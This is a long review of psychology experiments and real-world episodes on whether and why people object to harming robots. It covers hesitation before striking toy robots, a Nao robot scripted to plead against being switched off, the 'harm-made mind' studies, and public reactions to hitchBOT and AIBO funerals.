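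In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) timed how long people hesitated before hitting a robot. Each of the 101 participants watched a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that looks and moves like an insect, and was then told to hit it with a mallet. The toy moved for half of the participants and lay still for the others. Some first read that the toy was called Frank and was friendly, easily distracted and fond of the colour red. Others read that "this object" had been around the laboratory for a few months, had got out of the building and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing.

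People waited 3.5 seconds on average when there was no story, 5.4 seconds for Frank and 6.1 seconds for the object with a history. The effect of each story was barely significant, and only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the direction they had predicted. The effect was clearer when the toy had been lying still, when people waited an average of 6.5 seconds with a story and 2.6 without. When it had been moving, the averages were 5.1 and 4.4, a difference that could easily be chance. Darling and colleagues suggest that people who dislike insects may have reacted differently to the movement.

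The researchers also gave participants a questionnaire on empathy. People with high "empathic concern", a tendency to feel compassion for others, waited 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 for the rest. Darling and colleagues take this as evidence that people hesitated out of empathy, and not just for fear of breaking something valuable. In an interview, Darling said that people with high empathy responded "hugely" to the name and backstory but did not much care about the toy when it was just an object (Lalji (2015), *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*). The published correlations are more modest. Among people who saw the toy lying still, empathic concern had a correlation of 0.37 with hesitation when there was a story and −0.12 when there was none.

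This is decent evidence against the idea that people hesitate because of what the toy costs. If compassionate people were simply more careful with other people's property, they should have hesitated without a story too. The story might have made the toy seem more valuable to the laboratory, which compassionate people might care more about, but empathy for the toy is the simpler explanation. That empathy did not require a humanlike character, since people waited about as long before hitting the nameless object as before hitting Frank.

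Darling and colleagues do not report how many people refused, so their experiment cannot show how often people obey. They counted each refusal as a hesitation one second longer than the longest they had measured, and included it in the averages. Both toys also looked more like insects than people. Bartneck and Hu expect people to be more reluctant to destroy humanlike robots, just as people are more troubled by killing a horse than a mouse, but buying enough humanoids to test this would be very expensive.

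### An offer instead of an order

In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) let participants choose whether to switch off Nao, the small humanoid that Carlson and colleagues used in their experiment on insults. The 85 participants were nearly all students, with an average age of 23. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, planning a week of activities together and playing a game of choosing between things such as pizza and pasta. Nao joked and talked about its birthday with half of the participants, and kept to the task with the others. A hidden operator chose its responses from a script.

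The experimenter said over a loudspeaker that the data would take some time to save, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nao then begged 43 of the participants not to, and said it was scared that it would not brighten up again. It stayed silent with the other 42.

Of the people who heard Nao plead, 13 (30%) left it on. Only one of the 42 others did. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 45%, but the plea clearly made a difference. Whether Nao had been chatty or businesslike had no significant effect on whether people left it on.

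Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who had left Nao on to explain why.

| Reason for leaving Nao on | People |
|---|---|
| They felt sorry for it because it was scared | 8 |
| They did not want to act against its will | 6 |
| They had a free choice | 3 |
| They wondered whether it would go on interacting | 2 |
| They were afraid of doing something wrong | 2 |
| Its objection surprised them | 1 |

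Some people gave more than one reason. The two most common reasons both refer to what Nao said when it pleaded, and only 13 of these people had heard that, so at least one person gave both. Between 8 and 13 people therefore said they had left Nao on for its own sake, which is at least 19% of everyone who heard it plead.

A 21-year-old man wrote that a good human would not want to put anything or anyone in a position to feel fear. He seems to have meant that Nao could be frightened, though he may have been describing how he thinks a decent person behaves. People also tend to explain their actions in flattering ways, and pity is a more flattering explanation than not knowing how to work the button. Still, two people admitted they were afraid of doing something wrong.

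The people who did switch Nao off waited an average of 10.0 seconds after it finished speaking if it had pleaded, and 4.7 seconds if it had not. The longest waits, averaging 14.4 seconds, came when Nao had been businesslike before it pleaded, compared with 6.2 seconds when it had been chatty before it pleaded. If sympathy had caused the delay, people should have waited longer with the chatty Nao, because they liked it more. Horstmann and colleagues think participants were trying to make sense of an emotional outburst from a machine that had shown no emotion before.

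The switch-off times leave out the people who kept Nao on, who were presumably the most reluctant. Still, surprise explains the long pauses better than pity does. It does not explain the refusals, because only one of the 14 people who refused mentioned it.

### A dull task or a crying robot

Participants gave up nothing by leaving Nao on. Marieke Wieringa and her colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested whether people would put up with something unpleasant to spare a robot. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes one of their experiments, in which participants could shorten a boring task by shaking a robot. The longer they shook it, the less of the task they had to do. Most people had no problem shaking a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds, they chose the boring task instead.

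In related tests, people felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that seemed distressed and were less willing to shake it again. Wieringa says such a robot can make people slightly more inclined to believe it is in pain. Radboud University gives no sample sizes or percentages, so "most people" could mean 55% or 95%, and it does not say how long the boring task was.

The participants' choice is better evidence of reluctance than a pause of a few seconds, because they gave something up. But they may have just wanted to avoid an unpleasant noise, as people do when they shut off a car alarm. Researchers could test this by comparing the pitiful sounds with a noise that is equally unpleasant but doesn't resemble crying. The participants also reported guilt, which suggests that they felt more than irritation, since people don't usually feel guilty about a noise that merely annoys them.

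Most participants also agreed that robots should react realistically to mistreatment. According to Wieringa, they agreed because a realistic reaction signals that violent behaviour is not OK. This reason is about people, so someone can give it without thinking the robot can suffer.

A robot's cries or pleas may restrain people more than its humanlike appearance or manner does. In four experiments about a food delivery robot, completed in 2025, making the robot appear more humanlike did not reduce people's aggression towards it, and telling them that such robots take away jobs made no difference. Participants were more likely to attack the robot if they stood to gain from it than if they had a moral justification. In Wieringa's experiment people also stood to gain, by escaping a dull task, but most declined once the robot cried. Horstmann and colleagues similarly found that Nao's chatty, humanlike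 manner did not keep people from switching it off, but its plea stopped some of them. These experiments used different robots and different acts, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Standing by while somebody else does it

A person can also disapprove of mistreatment without trying to stop it. Most of the children who later objected to shutting Robovie in the closet had said nothing when it pleaded at the door.

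Experiments that use videos, such as the one by Yang and colleagues, cannot test whether people would step in, because nobody can intervene in a recording. A viewer who writes that somebody should have stopped the attackers might have kept quiet if she had been in the room.

### Why people hesitate and then do it anyway

Much seems to depend on how the experimenter asks. The table leaves out the experiments that did not report how many people complied.

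| What people had to do | How the experimenter asked | How many did it |
|---|---|---|
| Give a protesting robot 450 volts | Ordered them, and urged those who wanted to stop | 20 of 20 |
| Destroy a Microbug with a hammer | Ordered them, and urged those who hesitated | 25 of 25 |
| Switch off a pleading iCat | Told them once | 38 of 38 |
| Switch off a pleading Nao | Said that they could if they liked | 30 of 43 |
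| Switch off a silent Nao | Said that they could if they liked | 41 of 42 |

The iCat and Nao both pleaded not to be switched off, and the experimenter was out of the room both times. Switching off the iCat would do more harm, because its memory would be lost for ever. Yet everybody switched it off, while almost a third of people left Nao on. The most obvious explanation is that people were told to switch off the iCat but were only told that they could switch off Nao. But Nao also looks more human, and the experiments took place in different countries about a decade apart.

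Horstmann and colleagues asked participants whether they had taken the sentence about switching Nao off as a request (1) or a free choice (5). The average was 2.9, and the answers varied widely, so many people must have taken it as a request. Some of the 30 who switched Nao off despite its plea may have thought they were doing what the experimenter wanted. In that case, more people would have left Nao on if the choice had been clearer.

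The other explanations fit some of the results but not all. Fear of breaking expensive equipment could explain why people paused before using a hammer, but it does not explain well why they would hesitate to press an off button that the experimenter had pointed out. Politeness fits the iCat results well, since people apologised to the robot and waited longest to switch it off when it had been courteous and helpful. Most people find it hard to cut somebody off in mid-sentence, and they could carry that habit over to a talking machine without believing it has feelings. But politeness does not easily explain why eight people wrote that they felt sorry for Nao.

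The pauses alone are weak evidence of moral concern. Some people left Nao on, or did a dull task to avoid shaking a crying robot. Their choices are better evidence because they acted on their reluctance, and many described it as pity or guilt.

One possible reason so many people did what they were told is that they cared about the robot only a little, and cared more about not letting the experimenter down. Another is that the experiments gave everyone a reason to hurt the robot. People who object to robot-kicking videos are often objecting to cruelty for fun, and that objection doesn't apply when an experimenter says the study requires hurting the robot. In the same way, a person who would never torment a mouse may accept that a laboratory kills mice for research.

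However, an experimenter's reasons did not satisfy most of Milgram's participants when the learner was a person. People set aside any concern they have for robots more easily than their concern for people. This conflicts with viewers' ratings of the hoax video of engineers tormenting Atlas, in which Bartneck and Keijsers found no significant difference between abuse of the robot and abuse of the actor. It fits much better with what people say about rights, since most clearly do not consider robots equal to human beings.

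None of these results shows whether the people who spared a robot believed it could feel. Horstmann and colleagues were best placed to find out, because they gave participants a questionnaire about how alive Nao seemed, but they used only the likeability ratings in their analysis. They published their complete data set, so someone else could check whether the 13 people who gave in to Nao's plea thought it was more alive than the 30 who switched it off did.

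## Whether concern depends on seeing a mind in the robot

People who say a robot is not alive may still think it has feelings, or half think so while watching someone hurt it. If so, their concern is much like concern for an animal, and by "not alive" they mean only that the robot is a machine. Sixty percent of the children who met Robovie said it had feelings, and some people who watched robot abuse felt pity that they called irrational.

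Even a slight suspicion that a robot can feel can be enough to make people object to its abuse. A woman who thinks a cardboard box is almost certainly empty will still not kick it if a kitten might be asleep inside. So this explanation could be true even if most people say that robots feel nothing. If it is true, people should condemn the abuse of a robot much more when they think the robot is more likely to feel, and those who are sure it feels nothing should have only indirect objections, such as damage to property.

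### Experience and agency

Much of the research on this question uses the distinction between experience and agency that Gray, Gray and Wegner drew in 2007. They had 2,040 people compare 13 characters in pairs, including a five-year-old girl, a chimpanzee, a man in a vegetative state, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each comparison was about one of 18 mental capacities. For example, people judged whether the girl or the chimpanzee was more able to feel pain.

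The researchers averaged the answers for each character and looked for capacities whose scores tended to rise and fall together across characters. Eleven capacities to do with feeling formed one group, experience. The other seven, to do with thinking and acting, formed a second group, agency, which included morality and recognising emotions. Xianlin Li reports in The Harvard Crimson that respondents ranked God level with the robot on experience, and below a dead person.

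### How a wrong could create its own victim

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) built a theory of moral judgement on these two dimensions. They argue that people understand every moral wrong as involving two minds: an agent who intends the act and a patient who suffers from it. The agent needs agency, and the patient needs experience. Psychologists call the theory dyadic morality, because a dyad is a pair. If it is right, seeing somebody deliberately hurt a robot should change what people think of the robot:

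1. The viewer sees somebody deliberately do something that looks harmful, so there is an agent.
2. A wrong also needs a patient, and a patient is something that can suffer.
3. The robot is the only candidate, so the viewer becomes readier to think that it can feel pain.
4. Having credited the robot with pain, the viewer credits it with more of a mind in general.

Psychologists call the result the harm-made mind. It reverses the usual order, in which people notice that something can feel and then conclude that hurting it is wrong. Adrian Ward, who led the first tests, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, "Minds don't create morality, morality creates minds." He explains in Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* that people sense a wrong and infer that "someone must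 be there to receive that wrong".

If Ward is right, people may come to think that robots feel because they already condemn kicking them. Finding that people who condemn robot-kicking also tend to hold this belief is therefore not enough to show that the belief causes the condemnation.

Step 2 is the easiest to doubt, because people condemn some acts that seem to hurt nobody, such as desecrating a grave. Supporters of the theory reply that people see victims even in apparently harmless wrongs, and see more of them when they have to answer quickly. On this account, people first react to a wrong as if it had a victim, though they don't always think so after reflection.

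### Two stories about a robot called George

Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, tested the idea on a robot, a corpse and a patient in a vegetative state. In the robot story, Dr Richardson looks after George, a complex social robot that can detect and show emotions. Some participants read that he regularly oils its circuits, and others that he stabs a scalpel into its sensors because he envies its creator. People who read about the stabbing thought George was more capable of feeling pain and saw more of a mind in it overall. The smallest effect they reported was 0.38 standard deviations. Accidental harm did not have the same effect as deliberate harm.

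The effect reversed when the victim was conscious. Live Science describes a story in which a boss physically abuses a woman called Sharon. People who read it thought Sharon was less able to feel pain than did people who read a version without the abuse. Ward and colleagues conclude that people see more mind in a thing that seems to have little when it is harmed, but less in a person who is harmed.

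George's emotional abilities may have inflated the effect, since pain is easier to imagine in a robot that shows fear. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* by repeating the robot story with 429 people and then with 677 others. They told about half of each sample that George had no emotional abilities. In the second experiment, they also changed the story so that Dr Richardson had built George and stabbed it because he was bored with maintaining it. The table gives people's average agreement that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

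| | Oiled | Stabbed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, George shows emotions | 2.61 | 2.95 |
| Experiment 1, no emotional abilities | 1.84 | 2.09 |
| Experiment 2, George shows emotions | 2.14 | 2.73 |
| Experiment 2, no emotional abilities | 1.34 | 1.57 |

The stabbing raised the average in every row, so the harm-made mind effect seems to be real, but it is small. The stabbing accounted for 1% of the variation in answers in the first experiment and 2% in the second, and mostly moved people from strong to milder disagreement. What people had read about George's emotional abilities accounted for far more, 8% in the first experiment and 14% in the second.

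Participants also rated what Dr Richardson did, from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right). Ratings of the stabbing averaged 2.33 in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second, compared with about 5.1 for the oiling in both. Wieringa and colleagues found no significant difference in either experiment between ratings of the stabbing when George showed emotions and when George did not. If people condemned the stabbing because they thought George might feel it, they should have condemned it much more when George showed emotions.

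In both experiments, the gap between the stabbing and the oiling was wider when George showed emotions. The published statistics imply a difference of about 15%. Each result just missed significance (*p* = 0.079 and 0.082), but combining them gives a *p* of about 0.01. So perceived feeling seems to matter slightly, but most of the condemnation does not depend on it.

Damage to somebody else's property cannot explain the rest, because in the second experiment Dr Richardson had made George himself. People condemned him a little less than in the first experiment, so property may have played some part, but the researchers also changed other details. The new story, for example, stressed that he knew he was harming the robot, which may have encouraged readers to see it as a victim.

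The stabbing changed people's opinion of Dr Richardson much more than their opinion of George. In the first experiment, whether he stabbed or oiled the robot accounted for 36% of the variation in how helpful and caring people thought he was. In the second, it accounted for 22%. Wieringa and colleagues caution that people may simply dislike harmful actions. But that dislike would also give people a reason to condemn the stabbing without believing that George suffers.

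### A burn and a taser

Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, used pictures to separate harm from the intention behind it. Each of their 253 participants saw one computer-generated face, either human or robotic. Some faces had a burn. In every picture, a hand held either a taser or a flower towards the face.

The taser made no significant difference to how much feeling people saw in the face, although it should have if a deliberate wrong makes people see a mind. The burn did make a difference, accounting for about 3% of the variation. The test is not quite fair to the theory, because somebody who points a taser has not yet hurt anyone, and the picture did not show who had caused the burn. Küster and Swiderska also point out that a kind act has a recipient too, so the flower, like the taser, could have made people see more of a mind.

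They conclude that the harm-made mind occurs for both the robotic and the human face, but their evidence for the robot is weak. On a seven-point scale, the burn raised the robot's average mind rating by 0.28 in the pictures with the taser and by 0.16 in those with the flower. Only about 30 people saw each picture, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. About two-thirds of the overall effect came from a single comparison, in which the burn raised the rating of the human face with the flower by 1.32. That increase is also hard to reconcile with the story about Sharon, since harm was supposed to reduce the mind that people see in a human victim.

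People judged the taser more harshly when it was pointed at the human. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), ratings averaged 2.29 for the human face and 3.63 for the robotic one, which is only slightly below neutral. Bartneck and Keijsers used the hoax video and found no such difference between abuse of an actor and abuse of an Atlas robot, so their result may not hold more widely. The burn made people see more pain, but it did not significantly change how wrong they thought the act was.

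### Seeing more pain and less of a mind

Psychologists have often found that people dehumanise victims, denying them human qualities, perhaps to make the harm seem acceptable. Wieringa and colleagues think that both dehumanisation and its apparent opposite, the harm-made mind, happen to robots at once.

Their evidence comes from ratings of George's mind as a whole, which covered 18 capacities but not pain. The stabbing made almost no difference to the average rating, but the researchers found two opposing effects that nearly cancelled out. The stabbing raised the mind rating through its effect on perceived pain, by 0.13 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. Among people who gave George the same pain rating, it lowered the mind rating by 0.18 and 0.21.

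The result can also be explained without anyone dehumanising the robot. Suppose that each reader has a general readiness to see minds in machines, *u*, and that the stabbing adds *h* to the pain rating and changes nothing else. The pain rating is then *p* = *u* + *h*, and the mind rating is *m* = *ku*, where *k* is a positive number. Substituting *u* = *p* − *h* gives *m* = *kp* − *kh*. A researcher who controls for pain will find that the stabbing raised the mind rating by *kh* through pain and lowered it by *kh* directly, even though the stabbing did not change the mind rating.

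If one reader rates the robot George's pain at 3 after reading that a man oiled it, and another gives the same rating after reading that it was stabbed, the first reader is probably more inclined to see minds in machines. That reader will also tend to give higher ratings for everything else. If this explanation is right, the two effects should be equal in size and opposite in direction, which is close to what Wieringa and colleagues found.

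(One figure in their article makes the dehumanisation look dramatic. For the George that shows emotions, it gives an average experience rating of 3.35 after oiling and 2.39 after stabbing in the second experiment. The overall mind rating implies that the second number should be about 3.2, so 2.39 is probably a misprint.)

Küster and Swiderska measured dehumanisation more directly, and found less of it when the hand held out a flower than when it held a taser. The difference between the two objects accounted for 15% of the variation. But their questions were about things like treating the face as an object or as a means to an end. A participant can agree that the person with the taser is treating the face as an object without seeing it that way herself.

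Wieringa and colleagues suggest that a reader may immediately react to the stabbing as though George could be hurt, then reflect that it is only a robot. A reader may also play down George's mind to justify what happened to it, as some people do with the animals they eat, or because a machine with feelings is unsettling. The researchers did not test these possibilities, but they propose doing so by encouraging some participants to reflect and preventing others from reflecting.

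The philosophical article *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* describes a similar split, in which people treat social robots as if they had experiences, whatever they explicitly believe. This is one way to understand "half thinking" that a robot feels. It is different from thinking there is a small chance that the robot feels, just as a man who jumps at a rubber spider may have no doubt that it is rubber.

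### When sparing the robot costs human lives

Seeing a mind in a robot seems to matter more when protecting the robot means giving something else up. Sari Nijssen and colleagues (2019) gave people dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one individual to save a group of injured humans. According to Boing Boing, the individual was a human, a robot made humanlike to varying degrees, or a robot that was plainly a machine.

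Participants were less willing to sacrifice the robot when the researchers presented it as a conscious being with its own thoughts, pain and emotions, according to Radboud University's *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019). LMU Munich's *Robot saved, people take the hit* reports that many participants who had read about the robot's emotional qualities were ready to sacrifice the injured people instead.

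Describing the robot as able to feel made people more protective of it. The choices were hypothetical and had no real consequences, and few people would probably let strangers die to save a robot. The comparison between robots is still informative because everyone faced the same kind of hypothetical choice.

This seems to conflict with the experiments about George, in which describing a robot's emotions hardly changed how wrong people thought it was to stab it. One reason may be that Wieringa and colleagues said only that George could detect and show emotions, while Nijssen and colleagues described their robot as actually having them. The questions also differed. Stabbing a robot out of jealousy has no worthwhile benefit, so even a minor objection is enough to make it wrong. In the dilemmas, human lives depend on the choice, so only a robot that matters a great deal could be weighed against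 them.

If that is right, belief in a robot's feelings is tied more to how much people would give up to prevent harm to it than to whether they condemn cruelty. This fits the survey by De Graaf and colleagues, in which the middle group's expectations about robot feelings correlated more clearly with support for votes and wages than with support for basic protections.

### Which features make an AI seem wrong to harm

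In a conjoint experiment, which can compare many features at once, 1,163 Americans each saw 13 pairs of artificial beings and chose which of the two it would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions varied at random on seven of 11 features, so researchers can estimate how much each feature raises the chance that people will choose a being, averaged over its other features. The table compares beings that had a feature "to a great extent" with beings that did not have it at all. For bodies, the comparison is with having no body.

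| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 24 |
| Expresses emotions | 22 |
| Recognises emotions | 18 |
| Cooperates with humans | 18 |
| Has a humanlike body | 16 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12 |
| Communicates in human language | 11 |
| Acts autonomously | 11 |
| Runs a complex program | 9 |
| Has a robot-like body | 7 |

The table covers nine of the 11 features, counting the two kinds of body as one. The remaining two were the being's purpose and its intelligence. People thought it more wrong to harm a social companion than an AI with another purpose, by 8 to 12 points, and more wrong to harm a very intelligent being than a somewhat intelligent one, by 8 points.

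Emotion expression had one of the largest effects, which fits the idea that people care about robots because they seem to feel. But acting on moral judgements had about the same effect, and cooperation had a larger one than avoiding damage, even though avoiding damage looks more like a sign that something can be hurt. In Gray, Gray and Wegner's study, morality and recognising emotions belonged to agency, whereas according to dyadic morality, experience makes something a moral patient. People therefore seem to base their concern partly on how well an AI behaves towards others. The researchers who compared these features suggest that people find AIs threatening, and so give the most consideration to those that show good intentions.

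The experiment cannot show how wrong people think it is to harm any of these beings, because participants had to choose one even if they saw nothing wrong with harming either. The researchers also described behaviour and left participants to decide what was behind it, so some may have taken a being's moral judgement as a sign of a richer inner life. When the researchers asked 20 more people to explain their choices, almost half said they had picked the being whose features made it seem more human.

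### Robots that nobody can tell from people

Existing robots differ from people in so many ways that it is hard to tell why people deny them equal standing. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove these differences by asking about future robots that are indistinguishable from humans. The paper uses "speciesism" to mean giving something less moral worth because it does not belong to one's own species.

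In one of six experiments, 201 people saw the same photograph of a woman who worked in a health shop. Half read that she was human, and half read that she represented a robot that would look, move and talk exactly like a human and could do everything human employees do. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the human 7.0 and the robot 1.7 for qualities such as consciousness, a soul and empathy. For being a living organism, they rated the human 7.6 and the robot 1.0. They also liked the shop less when it employed the robot.

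De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots these qualities because robots are not biological. Many people said much the same in earlier interviews, and argued that being a living organism has value in itself. For them, the fact that a robot isn't alive is a reason to value it less, apart from whether it feels anything.

But the experiment does not show that people are prejudiced. Someone can accept its description of how the robot would look and behave and still reasonably doubt that the robot has a mind. Five of the six experiments also mainly measured how comfortable people would be with a robot, or how they would rate a business that employed one. A customer may prefer a human pharmacist without thinking that robots deserve less.

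The sixth experiment measured moral concern in 519 participants, who read about robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. Some also read that the robots wear out naturally and die. Others read that people send them to work in radioactive mines, where the damage kills them early. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, whether the robots could understand harm to themselves, and whether it would be wrong to harm them, exploit them, override their will or let them die unnecessarily.

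| What participants read | Understands harm | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from humans | 47 | 51 |
| Also wears out and dies naturally | 49 | 49 |
| Also dies early from work in radioactive mines | 40 | 35 |

Moral concern fell by about 15 points when the robots worked in the mines. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to motivated denial, in which people feel uncomfortable about using the robots this way and so persuade themselves that the robots do not understand what is happening to them. But in their analysis, the lower rating for understanding harm accounts for only 4.2 points of the 15.8-point fall relative to the first group and 5.0 points of the 14.2-point fall relative to the second, so roughly two-thirds or more of the fall has some other cause.

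Participants read that the mines were too dangerous for humans, so they may have thought it less wrong to send a robot because the alternative was to send a person. Someone could judge that a human life counts for more without denying that the robot has a mind. The experiment had no group that read about human miners, so it cannot show how much less participants cared about the robots than about people.

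The results suggest that people have at least two reasons for withholding status from robots. Many do not believe a robot could be conscious, even one that seems human in every way. Some also put humans first whatever a robot's mind is like, which would help explain why most participants in the AIMS survey did not support legal rights even for an AI they were supposed to imagine as sentient.

### People who condemn the act without seeing any pain

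The averages for George are low enough to prove that some people condemned the stabbing without agreeing that the robot could feel pain. In the first experiment by Wieringa and colleagues, people who had read about the stabbing rated George's ability to feel pain at about 2.5 on average, on a scale starting at 1. Anyone who agreed that George could feel pain must have answered at least 5. Since the average was only 1.5 points above the bottom of the scale, and each person who agreed was at least 4 points above it, at most 1.5 ÷ 4, or 38%, can have agreed.

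The same reasoning applies to wrongness. The average answer was 1.33 above the bottom of the scale, and anyone who did not call the stabbing wrong must have answered at least 4, which is 3 above the bottom, so at most 44% can have done so. This leaves at least 18% who said that the stabbing was wrong but did not agree that George could feel pain. A tighter calculation using Cantelli's inequality, which also accounts for how widely the answers spread, raises the minimum to about 32%. For the second experiment, the two calculations give minimums of 14% and 23%.

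The real figures are probably much higher, though some of these people will have been neutral or only mildly doubtful about George's pain. They may also have been thinking of Dr Richardson's character or the waste of a good robot. Perceived feeling therefore explains only a small part of why people condemn gratuitous cruelty to George. No similar estimate exists for how much people would sacrifice to protect a robot, but Nijssen and colleagues' results suggest that perceived feeling matters more there.

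A better study would ask people how likely it is that a robot has feelings, so that even those with a slight doubt could say so. It would ask before anyone harms the robot, since seeing the harm may change the answer. Some weeks later, the same people would watch somebody torment that robot for fun with the owner's permission, or smash an equally expensive machine that does not look or act like a living thing. If people who had put the chance of feeling at zero condemned tormenting the robot no more than smashing the other machine, their objection would be to the waste or the violence in general. If they condemned it more, something about the robot other than possible feeling must explain the difference.

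## What has happened to robots outside the laboratory

In nearly all of the studies so far, a researcher chose the robot and asked the questions. Robot owners, soldiers, vandals and legislators have also shown what they think of robots without being asked, so leading questions cannot explain their behavior. But they are not a random sample, there is usually nothing to compare the robot with, and strange reactions are more likely to make the news than ordinary ones.

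### Owners and their robot dogs

Sony began selling the robot dog AIBO in 1999, and owners soon discussed it in online forums. Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions*, analysed 6,438 forum postings. Of the members, 75% wrote about AIBO as technology, 49% wrote about it as lifelike in some way, 60% attributed mental states to it and 59% described a social rapport with it. If these percentages are shares of the same members, at least 35% both wrote about it as technology and attributed mental states to it (75 + 60 − 100).

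Members seldom wrote that AIBO deserved respect, had rights or could be morally responsible for what it did. *Researchers studying whether a robot dog is kids' best friend* (University of Washington, 2002) also reports that few members discussed AIBO in moral terms.

This is weak evidence that owners thought AIBO had no moral standing. On forums, owners of real dogs mostly write about food, vets and training, and seldom mention that dogs can be wronged, though nearly all of them believe it. Nobody asked the AIBO owners what they would think of somebody who beat one. Shen reports that when researchers asked children moral questions about AIBO, most of the children showed concern for it.

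Some Japanese owners have given their AIBO robot dogs funerals. Sony stopped repairing the old models in 2014, and a company founded by former Sony engineers now repairs them with parts from broken ones. Before the engineers take a donated AIBO apart, a Buddhist priest prays for it at a temple in Chiba, near Tokyo. The temple has held services for several hundred AIBOs.

Holding a service for an AIBO does not show that its owner thinks it was alive. Japanese temples also hold services for old dolls and broken sewing needles, so a service can be a way of thanking a thing for its use. The owners also know that engineers will remove the robots' parts afterwards, but this does not settle the question either, because people take parts from both organ donors and old cars.

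People outside Japan have also grieved for robots. Inquirer Technology's *Be wary of robot emotions; 'simulated love is never love'* (2019) describes a woman in Texas who was sad when Jibo, the friendly little robot in her home office, "died". Her sadness shows that she was attached to it, but not that she thought anyone had done wrong.

### Soldiers and bomb-disposal robots

Soldiers who dispose of bombs have good reason to think of their robots as equipment, because the robots approach bombs so that people don't have to. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 American military bomb-disposal specialists for her 2013 doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington. They were clear that the robots were tools, but they also gave them names. Some who said they were angry at losing an important tool added "poor little guy", or said that they had held a funeral for the robot.

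These robots have tracks, a gripper and cameras, so soldiers can evidently become fond of a machine that looks nothing like a person. It is harder to know how seriously they meant the funerals. People in dangerous jobs joke a lot, and a ceremony for a robot could also express relief that the bomb had not killed a soldier.

The specialists told Carpenter that their feelings did not affect their decisions, though she worried that a soldier might some day hesitate to send in a robot he liked. If they were right, they valued a robot's survival far less than a person's, whatever they felt about the robot. But their behaviour is little evidence about cruelty for fun, because sending a robot to a bomb serves a good purpose.

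### Spot and hitchBOT

In February 2015, Boston Dynamics released a video of its four-legged robot Spot, in which an employee kicks it to show that it can keep its balance. Many viewers commented that this looked cruel or felt wrong. The animal-rights group PETA told CNN that it would not lose sleep over the kick, since it deals with real animal abuse every day, but added that most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate. PETA's position was similar to that of the people this report is about, though it was describing other people's reaction and may have welcomed the publicity.

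The comments show that some people object unprompted to kicking robots, but not how many. When Küster and colleagues later asked about an attack on Spot, participants were almost neutral on average.

The destruction of hitchBOT drew a much bigger reaction. This robot could chat but not move around, so it had to ask strangers for lifts. *How do we feel when a robot dies* (Fraser, Zeller and colleagues, 2019) describes how it hitchhiked across Canada in 2014 and then travelled through Germany and the Netherlands. The robot set out across the United States in 2015, but vandals in Philadelphia destroyed it about two weeks later.

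Fraser and colleagues analysed the emotions in tweets about hitchBOT before and after the attack. Feelings towards the robot differed little between cultures, and its destruction set off a significant negative reaction. The researchers think people had formed an emotional connection with it and saw its destruction as morally wrong.

The evidence is better for the emotional connection than for the moral judgement, because someone who tweeted "this is awful" could have been expressing grief, condemnation or both.

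Many people probably did condemn the vandals, but they had ordinary reasons to. HitchBOT belonged to somebody, its makers had trusted strangers to look after it, and the vandals spoiled a journey that many people were enjoying. Its makers also posted a farewell in the robot's voice, saying that bad things sometimes happen to good robots, so the public heard from a victim, as the children did when Robovie complained about the closet. Comparing the reaction with tweets about a popular statue that vandals had smashed would help show how much of it was about hitchBOT as a character.

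### Children who attacked a robot in a shopping centre

Some of the best-documented attacks on a robot took place in a shopping centre in Osaka, where researchers sent a remotely operated Robovie 2 on patrol. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, written by Kate Darling, reports that the robot politely asked anyone in its way to step aside and went in the opposite direction if they did not. Some children blocked it on purpose, then began to kick, punch and shake it. One of them called it an idiot eight times, and on a couple of occasions a child hit it on the head with a bottle.

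The attacks happened mainly when children were in groups and no adult was near. Dražen Brščić and colleagues therefore programmed the robot to estimate its risk of abuse from how long an encounter had lasted, how crowded the area was and whether the people nearby were taller than 1.4 metres. If the risk was high, the robot headed for a taller person or a busier area so that an adult would step in. However, an adult might do that to protect expensive equipment or teach a child manners, and not for the robot's sake.

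Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 of the attackers, aged 5 to 9. IEEE Spectrum reports that 74% of these children described the robot as humanlike and 13% as machinelike. Half believed their actions were "stressful or painful" for the robot. Most had attacked it because they enjoyed doing so or were curious about how it would react.

About half of these children therefore hurt the robot even though they thought it could suffer. This report examines the reverse case, in which people object to the abuse of robots they do not believe are alive.

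The result comes from only 23 children, so the true proportion among young attackers could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Some children may have meant only that the robot could tell it was under attack. Others may have come to believe it could feel only after they attacked it, through the harm-made mind effect or because an adult who asks whether a kick hurt is suggesting that it might have. The researchers interviewed only children who had seriously abused the robot, so we cannot tell whether attackers were less likely than other children to think it could feel.

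A similar proportion of the children in the Seattle closet study said that Robovie had feelings. Most of them objected to how adults treated it, whereas the Osaka children mistreated their robot themselves.

The children in Seattle were older and lived in a different country, but the most important difference was probably the situation. The Seattle children had got to know Robovie and were answering an adult's questions about right and wrong. The Osaka children were with their friends and had no adult watching. Some of them might have told an interviewer that it is wrong to hit a robot, just as children who have hit their sisters usually agree that hitting is wrong.

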